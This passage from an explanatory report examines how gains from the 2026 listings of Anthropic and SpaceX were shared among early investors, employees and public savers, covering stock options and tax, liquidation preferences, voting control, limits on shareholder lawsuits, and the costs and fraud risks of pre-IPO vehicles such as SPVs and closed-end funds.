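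Savers therefore gained something from Anthropic's rise while it was private, through the large companies in the index. But $65 is only 0.65% of the fund, so a 28-fold rise since early 2024 added only slightly to the value of a retirement account, and families with little money in shares gained very little. If US households owned all of Amazon and Alphabet in the same proportions as they own shares generally, the bottom half would indirectly hold about $70 of Anthropic per household and the richest 1% about $155,000.

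### An early holder that sold too soon

FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, including money that customers had deposited with the exchange. After FTX collapsed, the managers of its bankruptcy estate had to sell its assets to repay customers and other creditors.

Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the estate's stake at about 8% and reports that institutions bought it in 2024 for $884 million. That sum appears to cover only about two thirds of the stake. FTX bought about 44.5 million shares for $500 million, at $11.23 each before the split. At the $30 that Google and Amazon paid in the 2023 and 2024 rounds, $884 million would have bought only 29.5 million. The estate sold the rest a few months later for about $450 million, for a total of roughly $1.3 billion.

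The estate made about 2.7 times FTX's investment, but the shares it sold would have been worth $37 billion at the IPO price and $56 billion on 4 December. The institutions that bought them, including an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, had made about 28 times their money by the IPO.

The sale supports the view that early prices were fair at the time. The estate had a duty to get a good price and offered a large block of shares to professional investors, who paid the same price as Google and Amazon. If it had been obvious in early 2024 that Anthropic would be worth $1.5 trillion, competing bidders would have driven the price far higher. The estate's need for cash may have weakened its bargaining position, but that alone could hardly explain a 28-fold gain. Critics can still complain that the law kept most savers from bidding.

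### How much could still come after the listing

The multiples earned in the private years cannot recur. For a buyer at $83 to make 324 times their money, Anthropic would have to be worth about $485 trillion, far more than all the world's listed shares. It would have to be worth nearly $9 trillion for that buyer to match even the 5.9 times earned by the September 2025 investors. In this respect, the prices are strong evidence for the view that the public came in too late.

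In dollars, the gain after the listing could still exceed the gain before it. The rise from $83 to $126 added about $780 billion to Anthropic's value in sixteen days. Most of that increase also went to early holders, because they still owned most of the company:

| Shares | Gain from $83 to $126 | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Sold in the IPO | $48 billion | 6% |
| Sold to business partners alongside the IPO | $13 billion | 2% |
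| Kept by existing holders | About $715 billion | 92% |

Some of the IPO shares changed hands during those days, so their gain went to successive owners, not only those who bought at $83. Savers will get a larger part of future gains only as early holders sell to them or their funds, and savers will then bear a larger part of any loss.

The figures do not yet support the critics' claim that late buyers pay for the exit of early holders. Early holders have very large gains that they could turn into cash, but anyone who bought at $83 and held until 4 December was also in profit. The price was volatile enough for this to change quickly. It had fallen to $73.85 in the week after the listing, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). If the shares fell by 35% from the December close, IPO buyers would be at a loss, while investors from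 the September 2025 round would still have almost six times their money.

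## What employees, early investors and public buyers each own

Early holders and public buyers own different things, and they paid different prices. Before a company lists, an employee may hold only a promise of shares, which can lapse, while an investor may hold shares with first claim on the money if another company buys the business. Public buyers get ordinary shares with little say in running the company and, at SpaceX, a narrower right to sue.

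### What employees hold

Employees usually earn a grant gradually over four years, a process called vesting. Under a common schedule, a quarter vests after one year and the rest in equal monthly amounts. An engineer who receives options on 10,000 shares of Larch, the invented AI company, and leaves after 18 months keeps options on 3,750.

An option is worth using only if the share price has risen above the price fixed at the start, and even then using it can be expensive. For the most common kind of option, US tax law treats the gap between the fixed price and the share's current value as pay. Suppose all 10,000 options have vested, each lets the engineer buy a share for $1, and Larch's common stock is now worth $150. Buying the shares costs $10,000, and a 40% tax on the $1.49 million gap adds almost $600,000. Larch is still private, so the engineer may be unable to sell any shares to pay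 the tax. Many companies also cancel vested options about 90 days after an employee leaves, so an engineer who can't afford the tax may have to stay at Larch or give up the options.

RSUs avoid this problem. The employee pays nothing for the shares, and private companies usually add a second condition that the company must list or be sold before the shares are delivered. The employee owes no tax until then, but owes it all at once. If the engineer has 10,000 RSUs when Larch lists at $300, they earn $3 million of taxable pay in one day. At a combined rate of 45%, they owe $1.35 million. Larch can keep 4,500 of the shares and pay the tax itself, which leaves the engineer with 5,500 shares worth $1.65 million.

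For years OpenAI gave its staff profit participation units instead of shares. It had capped the profits that investors could earn, and each unit was a right to part of the company's future profits. OpenAI had no profits to distribute, so in practice a unit's owner could get cash for it only when OpenAI let them sell it to an outside investor. The reorganisation of October 2025 replaced the units with ordinary stock.

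All these forms of pay leave employees dependent on one company. If the engineer has $100,000 in other savings, Larch shares make up 94% of their wealth, and Larch also pays their salary. In a bad year, they could lose their job and most of their savings at once. While Larch is private, they normally need its permission to sell shares and reduce that risk.

### Employees who owed tax on vanished gains

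After the technology boom of the late 1990s, some employees owed more tax on their shares than the shares were worth. They held incentive stock options, which Congress meant to favour. Employees owe no ordinary income tax when they exercise these options. If they then keep the shares for at least a year, and sell at least two years after the grant, the whole gain qualifies for the lower tax rate on long-term investments.

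Employees who exercised stock options could owe the alternative minimum tax, a second calculation meant to stop people with high incomes from avoiding tax through deductions. It counts the difference between the exercise price and the shares' market value on the day of exercise as income, even if the employee has sold nothing. Many people exercised options near the market's peak in early 2000 and kept the shares to qualify for the lower capital gains rate. By the time they had to pay the tax in April 2001, many technology shares had lost most of their value.

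Suppose Larch's engineer had exercised 10,000 such options at $1 when the shares were worth $300 each. At a rate of 28%, the tax on the $2.99 million paper gain is about $840,000. If the price has dropped to $30 by April, selling every share raises $300,000 and leaves the engineer about $540,000 short. A colleague who exercised at the same time but sold at $30 before the end of the year would owe tax only on the real gain of $29 a share, so the law treated employees who held on to their shares worst.

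The tax authorities did not have to forgive such debts. In *Speltz v. Commissioner* (2005), the US Tax Court upheld their refusal to accept a reduced payment from an Iowa couple whose shares in a telecommunications company had collapsed. In 2006 Congress made it easier to reclaim the tax, and in October 2008 it cancelled many of the unpaid bills, more than seven years after they had fallen due. It did not change the rule for people who exercise options now.

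Employees with RSUs are much safer because the company normally withholds some of the shares for tax on the day it delivers them. They can still owe tax if the company withholds too few. If Larch withheld only 3,500 of the engineer's 10,000 shares, the engineer would have 6,500 shares and still owe $300,000 in tax. If the price fell to $30 before the lock-up ended, those shares would be worth $195,000, less than the tax owed.

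### What staff turned into cash before a listing

Tender offers let employees reduce these risks, and both OpenAI and Anthropic arranged them well before any IPO. The offers also help employers retain staff, who are less tempted to leave for cash if they can sell shares. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was offering some AI researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million.

| Sale | Price or valuation | Size | Who could sell |
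|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late 2024 | $210 a share, $157 billion | Up to $1.6 billion | About 400 current and former staff, with grants over two years old |
| OpenAI, by August 2025 | $300 billion | $1 billion | Employees |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | Current and former staff, after two years |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $56.09 a share, $61.5 billion | Up to $2 million each | Current and former staff, after two years |
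| Anthropic, February 2026 | About $350 billion | $5 billion to $6 billion expected | Current and former staff |

SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, was the buyer in OpenAI's 2024 share sale, according to Fortune (2024). It later bought another $1 billion of employees' shares at the $300 billion valuation. Negotiations for that deal began before the talks about the larger sale of October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI did not let its investors sell in the October sale, so the money went to people who had worked there.

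OpenAI had authorised $10.3 billion of sales in October, up from an original target of $6 billion, but staff sold only about two thirds of that. Newsio (2025) cited a person briefed on internal discussions who said the company took the low turnout as a vote of confidence. The turnout is weak evidence of confidence, because OpenAI limited how much each person could sell. According to Parameter, it had raised the limit from $10 million to $30 million, and about 75 of the more than 600 sellers reached it. They received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total, while the other sellers averaged roughly $8 million each.

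Anthropic's first programme was more modest, buying back shares at the price investors had paid in March 2025, according to Maginative's *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation*. An employee who sold the maximum of $2 million gave up about 35,700 shares, worth almost $30 million at the IPO price.

The second programme came with the funding round of February 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that the valuation excluded the round's new money, so staff probably received close to what new investors paid, a split-adjusted $25.91 a share. Gülen (2026), in *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation*, put the likely size of the sale at $5 billion to $6 billion, depending on how many people took part. Shares sold for $6 billion would have been worth about $19 billion at the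 IPO price nine months later.

Maginative puts OpenAI's employee share sales up to early 2025 at about $2.7 billion. Adding the two later sales brings the total to roughly $10 billion, if the figures do not overlap. If Anthropic's staff sold as much as Gülen expected, employees of the two companies had sold about $16 billion of shares before either company listed.

These sales are evidence against the claim that early holders need savers to cash out. The buyers were professional investors or, in Anthropic's first programme, the company itself, and so far they have done far better from the deals than the sellers. The shares sold by OpenAI's October sellers have since roughly doubled in value on paper. But the sums were small compared with what early holders still own. OpenAI's $10 billion of share sales is less than 1% of its latest valuation. The company also decided when its staff could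 sell and how much, and only a stock exchange lets all holders sell regularly.

The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was considering a plan to let existing shareholders sell stock in the offering and then have them wait longer than usual to sell more. They ended up selling only about $2 billion of stock.

### Who gets paid first in a sale

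Investors in a private company usually avoid some of the risk that employees bear. A liquidation preference lets them get their money back before common stockholders receive anything, but it does not cap what they can earn if the company does well.

Suppose investors pay $20 billion for 20% of a private company, valuing it at $100 billion. They hold preferred stock with an ordinary liquidation preference, so when another company buys the business, they can either take their $20 billion back or convert their shares into common stock and take 20% of the price.

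| Sale price | Investors take | Common holders get | Common holders' 80% if all shares ranked equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $15 billion | Nothing | $12 billion |
| $40 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion | $32 billion |
| $100 billion | $20 billion | $80 billion | $80 billion |
| $150 billion | $30 billion | $120 billion | $120 billion |

If investors own a fifth of a company and hold a $20 billion liquidation preference, they would take the $20 billion in a $40 billion sale, because a fifth of the price is only $8 billion. The extra $12 billion would come from founders and staff. Above $100 billion, the investors do better by converting to common shares, and the preference no longer reduces anyone else's payout. The preference therefore matters to employees mainly when a company disappoints. Even a $15 billion sale would leave staff who had spent years earning shares with nothing,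 because the investors would take the whole price.

Participating preferred stock, a harsher kind of preference, pays its owners the money they put in and then their percentage of what remains. In the $40 billion sale, these investors would take $20 billion plus a fifth of the other $20 billion, or $24 billion in total, and common holders would get $16 billion.

Investors from different rounds may also rank differently. Suppose an earlier group had put in $10 billion and the company sells for $25 billion, which leaves nothing for common holders. If the newest investors are senior, they recover all their $20 billion and the earlier group gets $5 billion. If the two groups rank equally, they share the price in proportion to what they paid, so the newer group gets about $16.7 billion and the earlier one $8.3 billion.

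### When preferred stock becomes ordinary stock

At an IPO, preferred stock normally converts into common stock and the preference ends. If Larch fails after its IPO, someone who paid $200 for a preferred share and a saver who paid $300 at the IPO have equal claims on what is left.

Recent investors would get their money back first if the company were sold, but an IPO at a low price turns their shares into ordinary ones worth less than they paid. Some therefore negotiate a veto over such an IPO, or a guarantee, often called a ratchet, that the company will make up the difference in extra shares.

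Suppose Larch promised its second-round investors, who paid $200 a share, that each share would be worth at least $240 at the IPO. If Larch lists at $300, they get no extra shares. If it lists at $150, each of their 500,000 preferred shares converts into 1.6 common shares, so Larch issues 300,000 extra shares. If it lists at $60, each converts into four, and Larch issues 1.5 million extra shares. The lower the listing price, the more the guarantee dilutes other shareholders. Savers who buy at the IPO can offer a lower price to allow for the extra shares, provided the prospectus discloses them, so most of the cost falls on founders, staff and earlier investors.

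The payments company Square made a promise of this kind. In 2014, investors paid about $15.46 a share in a round that valued the company at $6 billion, and Square guaranteed them a 20% gain at its IPO. It listed at $9 a share a year later and had to give those investors extra shares worth about $93 million. Square was worth $2.66 billion just before the IPO, according to Stanford GSB (2017), so the $6 billion headline valuation had been a poor guide to what its common stock would sell for.

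In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) estimated how far such terms inflate the valuations of 135 US unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took each company's share terms from its legal filings and modelled what each class of share would receive if the company listed, was sold or failed. Reported valuations averaged 48% above the resulting fair value, and 14 companies had reported valuations more than double it.

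Common stock, which employees hold, was even more overvalued. Its headline price was on average 56% too high, so an employee who believed a share was worth $156 held one worth about $100. After Gornall and Strebulaev adjusted for the special terms, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion. These terms included guaranteed returns at an IPO (15% of the companies), vetoes over low-priced IPOs (24%) and seniority over all other investors (30%).

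Frontier AI companies are unlikely to have been overvalued by as much for this reason. Anthropic had raised at most $141 billion before its IPO, while investors in May valued it at $965 billion. Even if every dollar raised had carried an ordinary preference, Anthropic's value would have had to fall by some 85% before common holders were left with nothing. A preference can still be worth a lot to the newest investors after a smaller fall. If OpenAI's March investors have paid all of the $122 billion they promised and hold such a preference on it, they would get that sum back if the company were sold for $400 billion. Their percentage stake alone would bring them $57 billion, so the preference would leave $65 billion less for everyone else.

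### What votes public buyers get

After Anthropic listed, a founder's share carried the same claim on its profits as a saver's, with no right to a larger dividend or an earlier payout, though the founders have kept control by other means. Anthropic plans to pay no dividends, Mowshowitz notes, so for now a saver who wants cash has to sell.

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, three of which carry no claim on profits. Retail investors can buy only Class A, which has one vote a share. However many Class A shares exist, together they hold 49.9% of the general vote, which covers ordinary shareholder business. The other 50.1% belongs to a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven founders own. They could give away almost all their other shares and keep that majority. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon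 Musk* that each founder had about 240 million Class A shares, so together they owned about 9% of the company after the IPO. If they carry out their donation pledges, they will own about 2%.

The general vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to keep the company focused on its public mission, elects the other four through a single share. Its trustees cannot hold a financial stake in Anthropic. Zinner reports that they include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and that they choose their own successors. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as saying that the founders could overrule the trust if employees joined them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which let them vote on a few limited matters. Public shareholders have no comparable role, and Lichtenberg quotes the company's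 warning that they generally cannot change any result "regardless of how they vote".

There are two exceptions. If the founders cannot reach a majority, their share's votes follow the split among Class A holders, which would let the public decide. The founders' share also lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained at their company for 90 days. The trust's share has no end date.

A saver also buys into a company that may put other goals ahead of profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1* (2026) explains that directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people affected by the company's conduct, and against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Shareholders who disagree with how the directors do this can sell their shares but cannot vote the directors out.

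SpaceX achieves a similar result with fewer share classes. The public's Class A shares have one vote each and Class B shares have ten. Class B holders also elect a majority of the directors by themselves, according to SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026). With ten votes a share, someone with a small stake can outvote everyone else. If Class B makes up a fraction *x* of the company, it has half the votes when 10*x* = 1 − *x*, so *x* = 1/11, the 9.1% that Morningstar reports. Elon Musk owned far more than that. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter that pension funds and other large investors sent to SpaceX three days before it listed, put his share of the votes at 85.1% before the offering.

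| | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Votes per public share | One, with a ceiling of 49.9% on all Class A | One |
| Who controls the general vote | Seven founders, through one share | Musk, mainly through ten-vote shares |
| Who elects most directors | The trust | Class B holders |
| When control lapses | When too few founders remain; never for the trust's share | No time limit |

The Council objected that only the Class B holders, whom Musk controls, could remove him from the board or from his jobs as chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer. It asked SpaceX to give every share one vote, or at least do so within seven years. It also objected that Musk and some other directors could keep business opportunities for themselves and compete with SpaceX. That could affect shareholders' returns, because SpaceX does a good deal of business with Tesla and other companies tied to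 Musk. If a profitable project could go to either SpaceX or one of those companies, public shareholders would have no way to insist that SpaceX get it.

OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation gave the OpenAI Foundation the power to appoint the company's board. Unless OpenAI changes this arrangement before it lists, its public shareholders will have little control over the company.

### What a vote is worth

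Defenders of founder control can point to good returns. According to Jay Ritter's figures, cited by Lichtenberg, technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Companies with more than one class made up 41% of all US IPOs in 2025, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

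Weak voting rights did not necessarily make these shares perform better. Only founders whose companies are in great demand can insist on control, so their companies probably differed from the others before they listed. Three years is also a short period for testing the Council's complaint that unaccountable managers do damage over the longer term, when a founder may no longer be the best person for the job.

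Anthropic's share prices also suggest that buyers paid nothing extra for a vote that cannot change the outcome. Its business partners paid $83 a share for Class N stock, which has no general vote, and the public paid the same price for Class A. The comparison is not exact, because Class N shares usually become Class A when a partner sells them to an unconnected buyer.

The partners can influence Anthropic through contracts that savers with a claim on the same kind of profits do not have. Zinner describes contracts that let suppliers decide when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent on equipment. Broadcom, for instance, supplies computing equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money for some of the payments and now owns about $1 billion of Anthropic stock. There is no sign that a supplier has used these rights to pressure the company.

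Most savers would not vote their shares, and those who invest through a fund leave voting to its managers. They can still benefit when large institutions vote against excessive pay or a failing chief executive. Founder control weakens that protection, even for savers who don't vote.

### The right to sue

Lawsuits matter more to shareholders whose votes count for little. Suppose a saver owns ten SpaceX shares and loses $400 because the company misled investors. Suing alone would cost far more than $400, so no lawyer would take the case. In a class action, one shareholder sues on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the lawyers take their fees from the combined award.

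SpaceX's bylaws bar shareholders from suing as a group, whichever court or tribunal hears the case. They also waive the right to a jury. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog, describes how a dispute passes through the system:

1. Shareholders must first take most claims to the Texas Business Court, a state court.
2. If a final judgment holds that this court cannot be the only place to bring the claim, the dispute goes to private arbitration.
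3. If arbitration is unavailable too, and the federal court in Houston lacks jurisdiction, the case goes to the state courts of Harris County, Texas.

Senator Warren's objection to arbitration therefore concerned only part of the system, and the ban on class actions could matter more. The ban's legal strength depends on the kind of claim. US law lets only federal courts hear claims under the Securities Exchange Act, which covers fraud in a company's statements after it lists. SpaceX's system steers these claims towards arbitration, where a federal statute strongly protects bans on group claims. Claims over a misleading prospectus can go to the Texas court, where SpaceX has to defend the ban as an ordinary contract term and the outcome is less certain, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*. The ban also protects the banks that sold the shares.

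Until September 2025, the SEC would not have let a company go public on such terms. It then announced that forced arbitration would no longer hold up an IPO, but left the courts to decide whether the terms were valid. Consumer Finance Monitor found few rulings on class-action bans separate from arbitration, and those conflict. It is also unclear whether buying shares on an exchange counts as consent to the bylaws. In Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*, lawyers said that shareholders would certainly challenge the system and that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

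A shareholder can also sue directors on the company's behalf, for instance over gross mismanagement. This is called a derivative action, and any money recovered goes to the company. SpaceX allows such suits only by holders of at least 3% of its shares, the highest threshold that a 2025 Texas law permits, according to The Texas Lawbook. Fortune (2026) calculated before the IPO that 3% would cost at least $45 billion and that probably only Musk owned enough. Musk would also be one of the most likely defendants.

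Even without these limits, many savers would lose their best legal claim within months. Federal law gives buyers a strong right to compensation if a registration statement was misleading, but they must prove that their shares came from the offering it covered. Once early holders start selling, their shares mix with those sold in the IPO, and most buyers can no longer prove this. The Council complained that SpaceX's lock-up, which releases shares in stages, makes this happen sooner. A saver who gets SpaceX shares later through an index fund may have no such claim.

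Anthropic's shareholders have more protection, largely because it is incorporated in Delaware. The state bars its companies from forcing internal disputes, such as claims that directors neglected their duties, into arbitration. A court could still rule that federal arbitration law overrides the ban, but no company has yet tested it the way SpaceX has tested the SEC's new policy. Delaware also lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, sue over how directors balance profit against its other purposes if together they own at least $2 million of its stock. At Anthropic's IPO price that was about 24,000 shares, which a group of savers could plausibly hold between them.

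Companies have a serious argument for limiting class actions. They pay many settlements themselves or through insurance, so current shareholders bear part of the cost of compensating people who bought at the wrong time. A saver who owns the shares throughout may pay for both sides' lawyers and gain little. But the threat of a class action discourages companies from misleading investors, and individual claims for $400 cannot replace that deterrent.

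SpaceX disclosed its limits before the IPO, so buyers could have offered less for the shares or refused them. A pension fund that picks its own investments still has that choice, but savers in an index fund generally do not.

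## What it cost to buy in before a listing

Savers who could not buy private shares in SpaceX or Anthropic could buy investments meant to track the shares' value. Brokers sold stakes in partnerships that held private shares or had been promised some. A few listed funds owned small amounts, and cryptocurrency platforms sold tokens named after the companies. Almost none of these buyers became shareholders in the AI companies themselves.

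| Route | What the buyer owns | Main cost | Way out before the company lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special purpose vehicle (SPV) | Part of a company or partnership set up to hold one asset | Entry fee, yearly fee and a share of profit | Find another buyer |
| Listed closed-end fund | A share in the fund | Any excess of the price over the value of the holdings | Sell on the exchange |
| Fund with periodic redemptions | A share in the fund | Yearly fee | Wait for the fund's next buyback |
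| Exchange-traded fund with a private slice | A share in the fund | Yearly fee, for a small holding | Sell on the exchange |
| Token | A claim on whoever issued the token | Any excess over the value of the assets behind it | Sell to another token buyer |
| Perpetual future | A bet with other traders | Regular payments, and the risk of forced closure | Close the bet |

### Special purpose vehicles and their fees

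Suppose an early employee of Larch wants to sell $1 million of shares. A broker sets up an SPV to buy them and sells stakes in it to 20 people at $50,000 each. Larch's list of shareholders names the SPV but not the 20 investors, who have no vote at Larch and no right to see its accounts. They rely on the SPV's manager to hold the shares and eventually hand them over. Glen Anderson, who runs the brokerage Rainmaker Securities, said people in this market "are just trading units, not trading shares" (Garfinkle, 2026, *As SpaceX goes public, a $100 billion shadow market faces a reckoning*). Estimates of all US trading in existing shares in private companies in 2025, much of it through SPVs, range from $62.5 billion to $120.9 billion.

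Now suppose the SPV keeps 5% of each investor's money at entry and 20% of any profit, and Larch's shares rise by 50%. From a $10,000 investment, $500 goes on the entry fee and $9,500 buys shares, which grow to $14,250. That is $4,250 more than the investor paid in, and the manager takes 20% of that profit, or $850. The investor ends up with $13,400, a gain of 34% on a 50% rise in the shares.

Many SPVs do not own shares directly but hold a stake in another SPV, which may hold a stake in a third. Each has its own manager and charges its own fees. If every layer charges 5% and 20%, the results are as follows:

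| Number of SPVs between buyer and shares | Shares rise 50% | Shares fall 50% | Rise needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Buyer gains 34% | Buyer loses 52.5% | 5% |
| Two | Buyer gains 22% | Buyer loses 55% | 12% |
| Three | Buyer gains 13% | Buyer loses 57% | 21% |

Real terms can be much worse. *Inside the fraud-ripe feeding frenzy to snag Anthropic shares* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes an unnamed market insider who had seen several SPVs with more than four layers, with fees of 20% upfront, 2% a year and over 30% of the profit. Over five years, the fixed fees alone would take $3,000 of a $10,000 investment. If the managers deducted it all upfront, the shares would have to rise by 43% for the buyer to break even. But large institutions also use SPVs, and a single SPV with modest fees and proof that it owns the shares can be a reasonable way to invest.

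### Promises of shares

Some SPVs own no shares. According to BNN Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO leaves some private share buyers unsure what they own* (2026), SPVs selling access to SpaceX often pooled investors' money to buy a right to purchase shares later. In a forward contract, for example, an employee takes the money now and promises to deliver the shares after the company lists.

The buyer of a forward contract depends on the seller's honesty and solvency. If the shares have risen tenfold by the listing, the seller has a strong reason to look for a flaw in the contract. If the seller has gone bankrupt, the buyer may have to file a claim alongside other creditors. Mitchell Littman, a lawyer who advises SPV managers, told BNN Bloomberg that buyers are "relying on the counterparties in these transactions and their reputations".

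Even people who know the industry could not always check what they had bought. One SpaceX investor, a former chief executive of Axiom Space, told BNN Bloomberg, "I hope I didn't get duped", and said there was no way to know. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Blockbuster IPO Lures Investors Into Murky Private Deals* (2026) reports that some buyers were paying before legal questions about ownership were settled.

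### Anthropic's warning that transfers were void

Anthropic (2026) warned on 11 February that its bylaws require the board to approve any transfer of its stock, or of any interest in it. A transfer without approval is void, and Anthropic will not treat the buyer as a stockholder. The company said that it does not permit special purpose vehicles (SPVs) to acquire its stock, and that forward contracts and tokens sold to the general public might be worthless.

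A void share transfer never legally happened, whereas a voidable contract stands until one side cancels it, according to OnlyCFO, a newsletter for finance executives. The board cannot make a void transfer valid by approving it later, and a court will not enforce it. The buyer could still try to recover the money from the seller, but would have missed any rise in the share price.

Anthropic updated the warning on 12 May, during a rush to buy. Quartz (2026) reported that the new version listed eight firms as unauthorised, including Forge Global and Hiive, two of the best-known marketplaces for private shares. Both replied that they handled only transfers the company had approved. Sydecar, which does paperwork for SPVs, said the people running each deal were responsible for obtaining consent. Unicorns Exchange said it only introduced buyers to sellers.

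The company soon began removing names from the list, and by August only Unicorns Exchange remained. Anthropic also softened the text, which in May had said that anyone claiming to sell its shares to the public was probably either committing fraud or offering something that might have no value. The later version omits the accusation of fraud, though it says that removing a firm from the list does not mean Anthropic approves of its products.

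Enforcing the rule would have been difficult. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* gives several reasons:

- An SPV may sign a contract with an approved shareholder who keeps the shares and passes on the gains. Nothing changes on Anthropic's books, so the company can hardly detect it.
- Under Delaware law, a restriction that a company adds after someone has acquired shares generally needs that holder's agreement.
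- Challenging many small investors in court could have delayed the IPO.

Garfinkle adds that it was widely known in the market that Anthropic's own list of shareholders included SPVs, despite its stated ban. Some may have had approval or bought before the restrictions applied. Outsiders could not tell these from the rest, so buyers learned from the warning that they might own nothing, but it did not help them find out whether that was the case.

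Demand barely fell. Quartz reported that trading in private shares implied a value of about $1 trillion for Anthropic in May, although its latest completed round had valued it at $380 billion. If those platforms counted shares as Anthropic did, $1 trillion was roughly $65 a share after the later split, two and a half times what investors had paid in February. A buyer at that price was about 27% ahead at the IPO price of $83, or 16% after an SPV's fees of 5% and 20%. So buyers could make money even after paying a large markup, provided the shares existed and the transfer was valid.

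### Selling a place in the IPO

In November, days before the IPO, some investors began to sell shares they had not yet received. Lasmarias (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report in *Anthropic Isn't Public Yet, but Access Already Comes With a Markup*, wrote that the block of up to $500 million that JonesTrading was marketing consisted of allocations large investors expected to get in the IPO. Dina relied on the same report but described the sellers as early investors. If Lasmarias is right, the block does not show that Anthropic's existing shareholders were trying to sell their shares.

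Including the fee of 3% to 5%, a buyer would pay $85.49 to $87.15 a share and would need approval from the seller and a bank working on the offering. The shares opened at $111.50 and ended the following day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Anyone who received shares through such a deal therefore did much better than a saver who bought at the opening price. The sellers would collect up to $25 million in fees for shares they had not yet paid for.

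Lasmarias also describes an SPV offering more than $1 billion of existing Anthropic shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion to $1.6 trillion, plus a fee. Its buyers would therefore pay around the eventual IPO price for an investment much harder to sell than a listed share.

### What SPV investors received after the listing

SPV investors usually have to wait for their shares after a listing, because the lock-up usually covers the SPV's shares too and the manager can't pass them on until they are released. SpaceX's lock-up releases shares in stages, and Morningstar reports that the last stage for most holders comes on 9 December 2026, 180 days after the listing. Vested, an investment platform, told its customers in *SpaceX Private Market Investments* to expect a wait of about six months before it moved the shares to their brokerage accounts.

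Investors further down a chain of SPVs wait longer for their shares. Justin Ernest, whose firm Sabertooth Capital invests mainly in SPVs that hold shares directly, said that such an SPV has 30 days to distribute its stock. Each SPV below it can start only after receiving its own shares. Ernest estimated in TechCrunch's *SpaceX SPV investors won't know their true holdings until post-IPO lock-ups lift* (2026) that investors at the bottom might wait eight or nine months, until early 2027, for their final shares.

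Investors in an SPV may also get fewer shares than they expect, since a manager can take the fee in stock. In the single-SPV example, the investor's $13,400 is the value of 94% of the shares that the SPV bought with that investor's money. With three SPVs, the investor gets about 88%. Investors also can't sell while they wait, so they bear any fall in the price.

It is too early to know how many investors who bought into SpaceX through SPVs will receive what they paid for. Most of those who bought into Anthropic this way will have to wait until at least spring 2027.

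### Fraud and hidden markups

Fraudsters have long sold shares they do not have. In 2011, FINRA warned savers about people offering shares in Facebook and other well-known companies before those companies listed. The SEC has published similar advice. In 2022 it sued StraightPath Venture Partners, alleging that the firm had raised at least $410 million from more than 2,200 investors for funds of pre-IPO shares while concealing markups.

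More recently, federal prosecutors charged Giovanni Pennetta with selling millions of dollars' worth of nonexistent shares in Anduril, which makes military technology. Garfinkle reports that the authorities caught him trying to flee through a New York airport.

Hidden fees are probably more common than invented shares. Clara Vydyanath, a fund manager who has worked in this market since 2018, told Garfinkle there was "not that much fraud, but a lot of misrepresentation". Two lawsuits from 2026 give an idea of what that can involve:

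- A Florida fund manager says that the seller of a SpaceX SPV advertised it as "0/0", meaning no yearly fee and no share of profit. According to InvestmentNews' *Florida fund manager hits WCEP with fraud suit over SpaceX '0/0' pitch* (2026), the suit alleges secret markups and a hidden claim to 17.5% of the profit.
- A California investor put about $3.3 million into a fund holding more than twenty private companies between 2020 and 2022. The investor alleges hidden markups on SpaceX and the payments company Stripe, and says the fund then cut off access to the account, InvestmentNews' *Investor says pre-IPO fund hid markups on SpaceX, Stripe stakes* (2026) reports.

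A markup has the same effect as an entry fee, but the buyer can't see it. If a manager buys Larch shares at $200 and puts them into an SPV at $240, a sixth of the investors' money goes to the markup before any stated fee. Samir Kaji, who runs the private-markets platform Allocate, told Garfinkle that failing to disclose the total cost across many layers is also fraud.

### Listed funds that trade far from the value of their holdings

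Investors who are not accredited normally cannot buy into an SPV, but anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in a listed closed-end fund. These funds issue a limited number of shares, which then trade on an exchange. A fund's net asset value (NAV) is the estimated value of its holdings per share. Shareholders cannot redeem their shares with the fund at NAV, so they have to sell to another buyer, at a price that may be far above or below it.

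Suppose a fund has a NAV of $10 but trades at $20, a premium of 100%. Over the next year its holdings rise by 40%, which takes the NAV to $14. If the premium disappears over that year, the fund's price falls to $14. Someone who paid $20 has lost 30%, even though they were right that the companies would gain value.

Destiny Tech100, a fund that listed in March 2024, was a more extreme case. Within two weeks, its price briefly reached $105, about twenty times the NAV. The price later fell, but the fund remained expensive for most of the next two years. CEF Connect's *Destiny Tech100 Inc* (2026) put its average premium over the year to 29 May 2026 at 235%, meaning a saver paid $3.35 for each dollar of holdings, and its highest at 659%.

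| Date | Price | NAV used | Premium or discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2026, two weeks before SpaceX listed | $52.50 | $19.97 (December 2025) | 163% premium |
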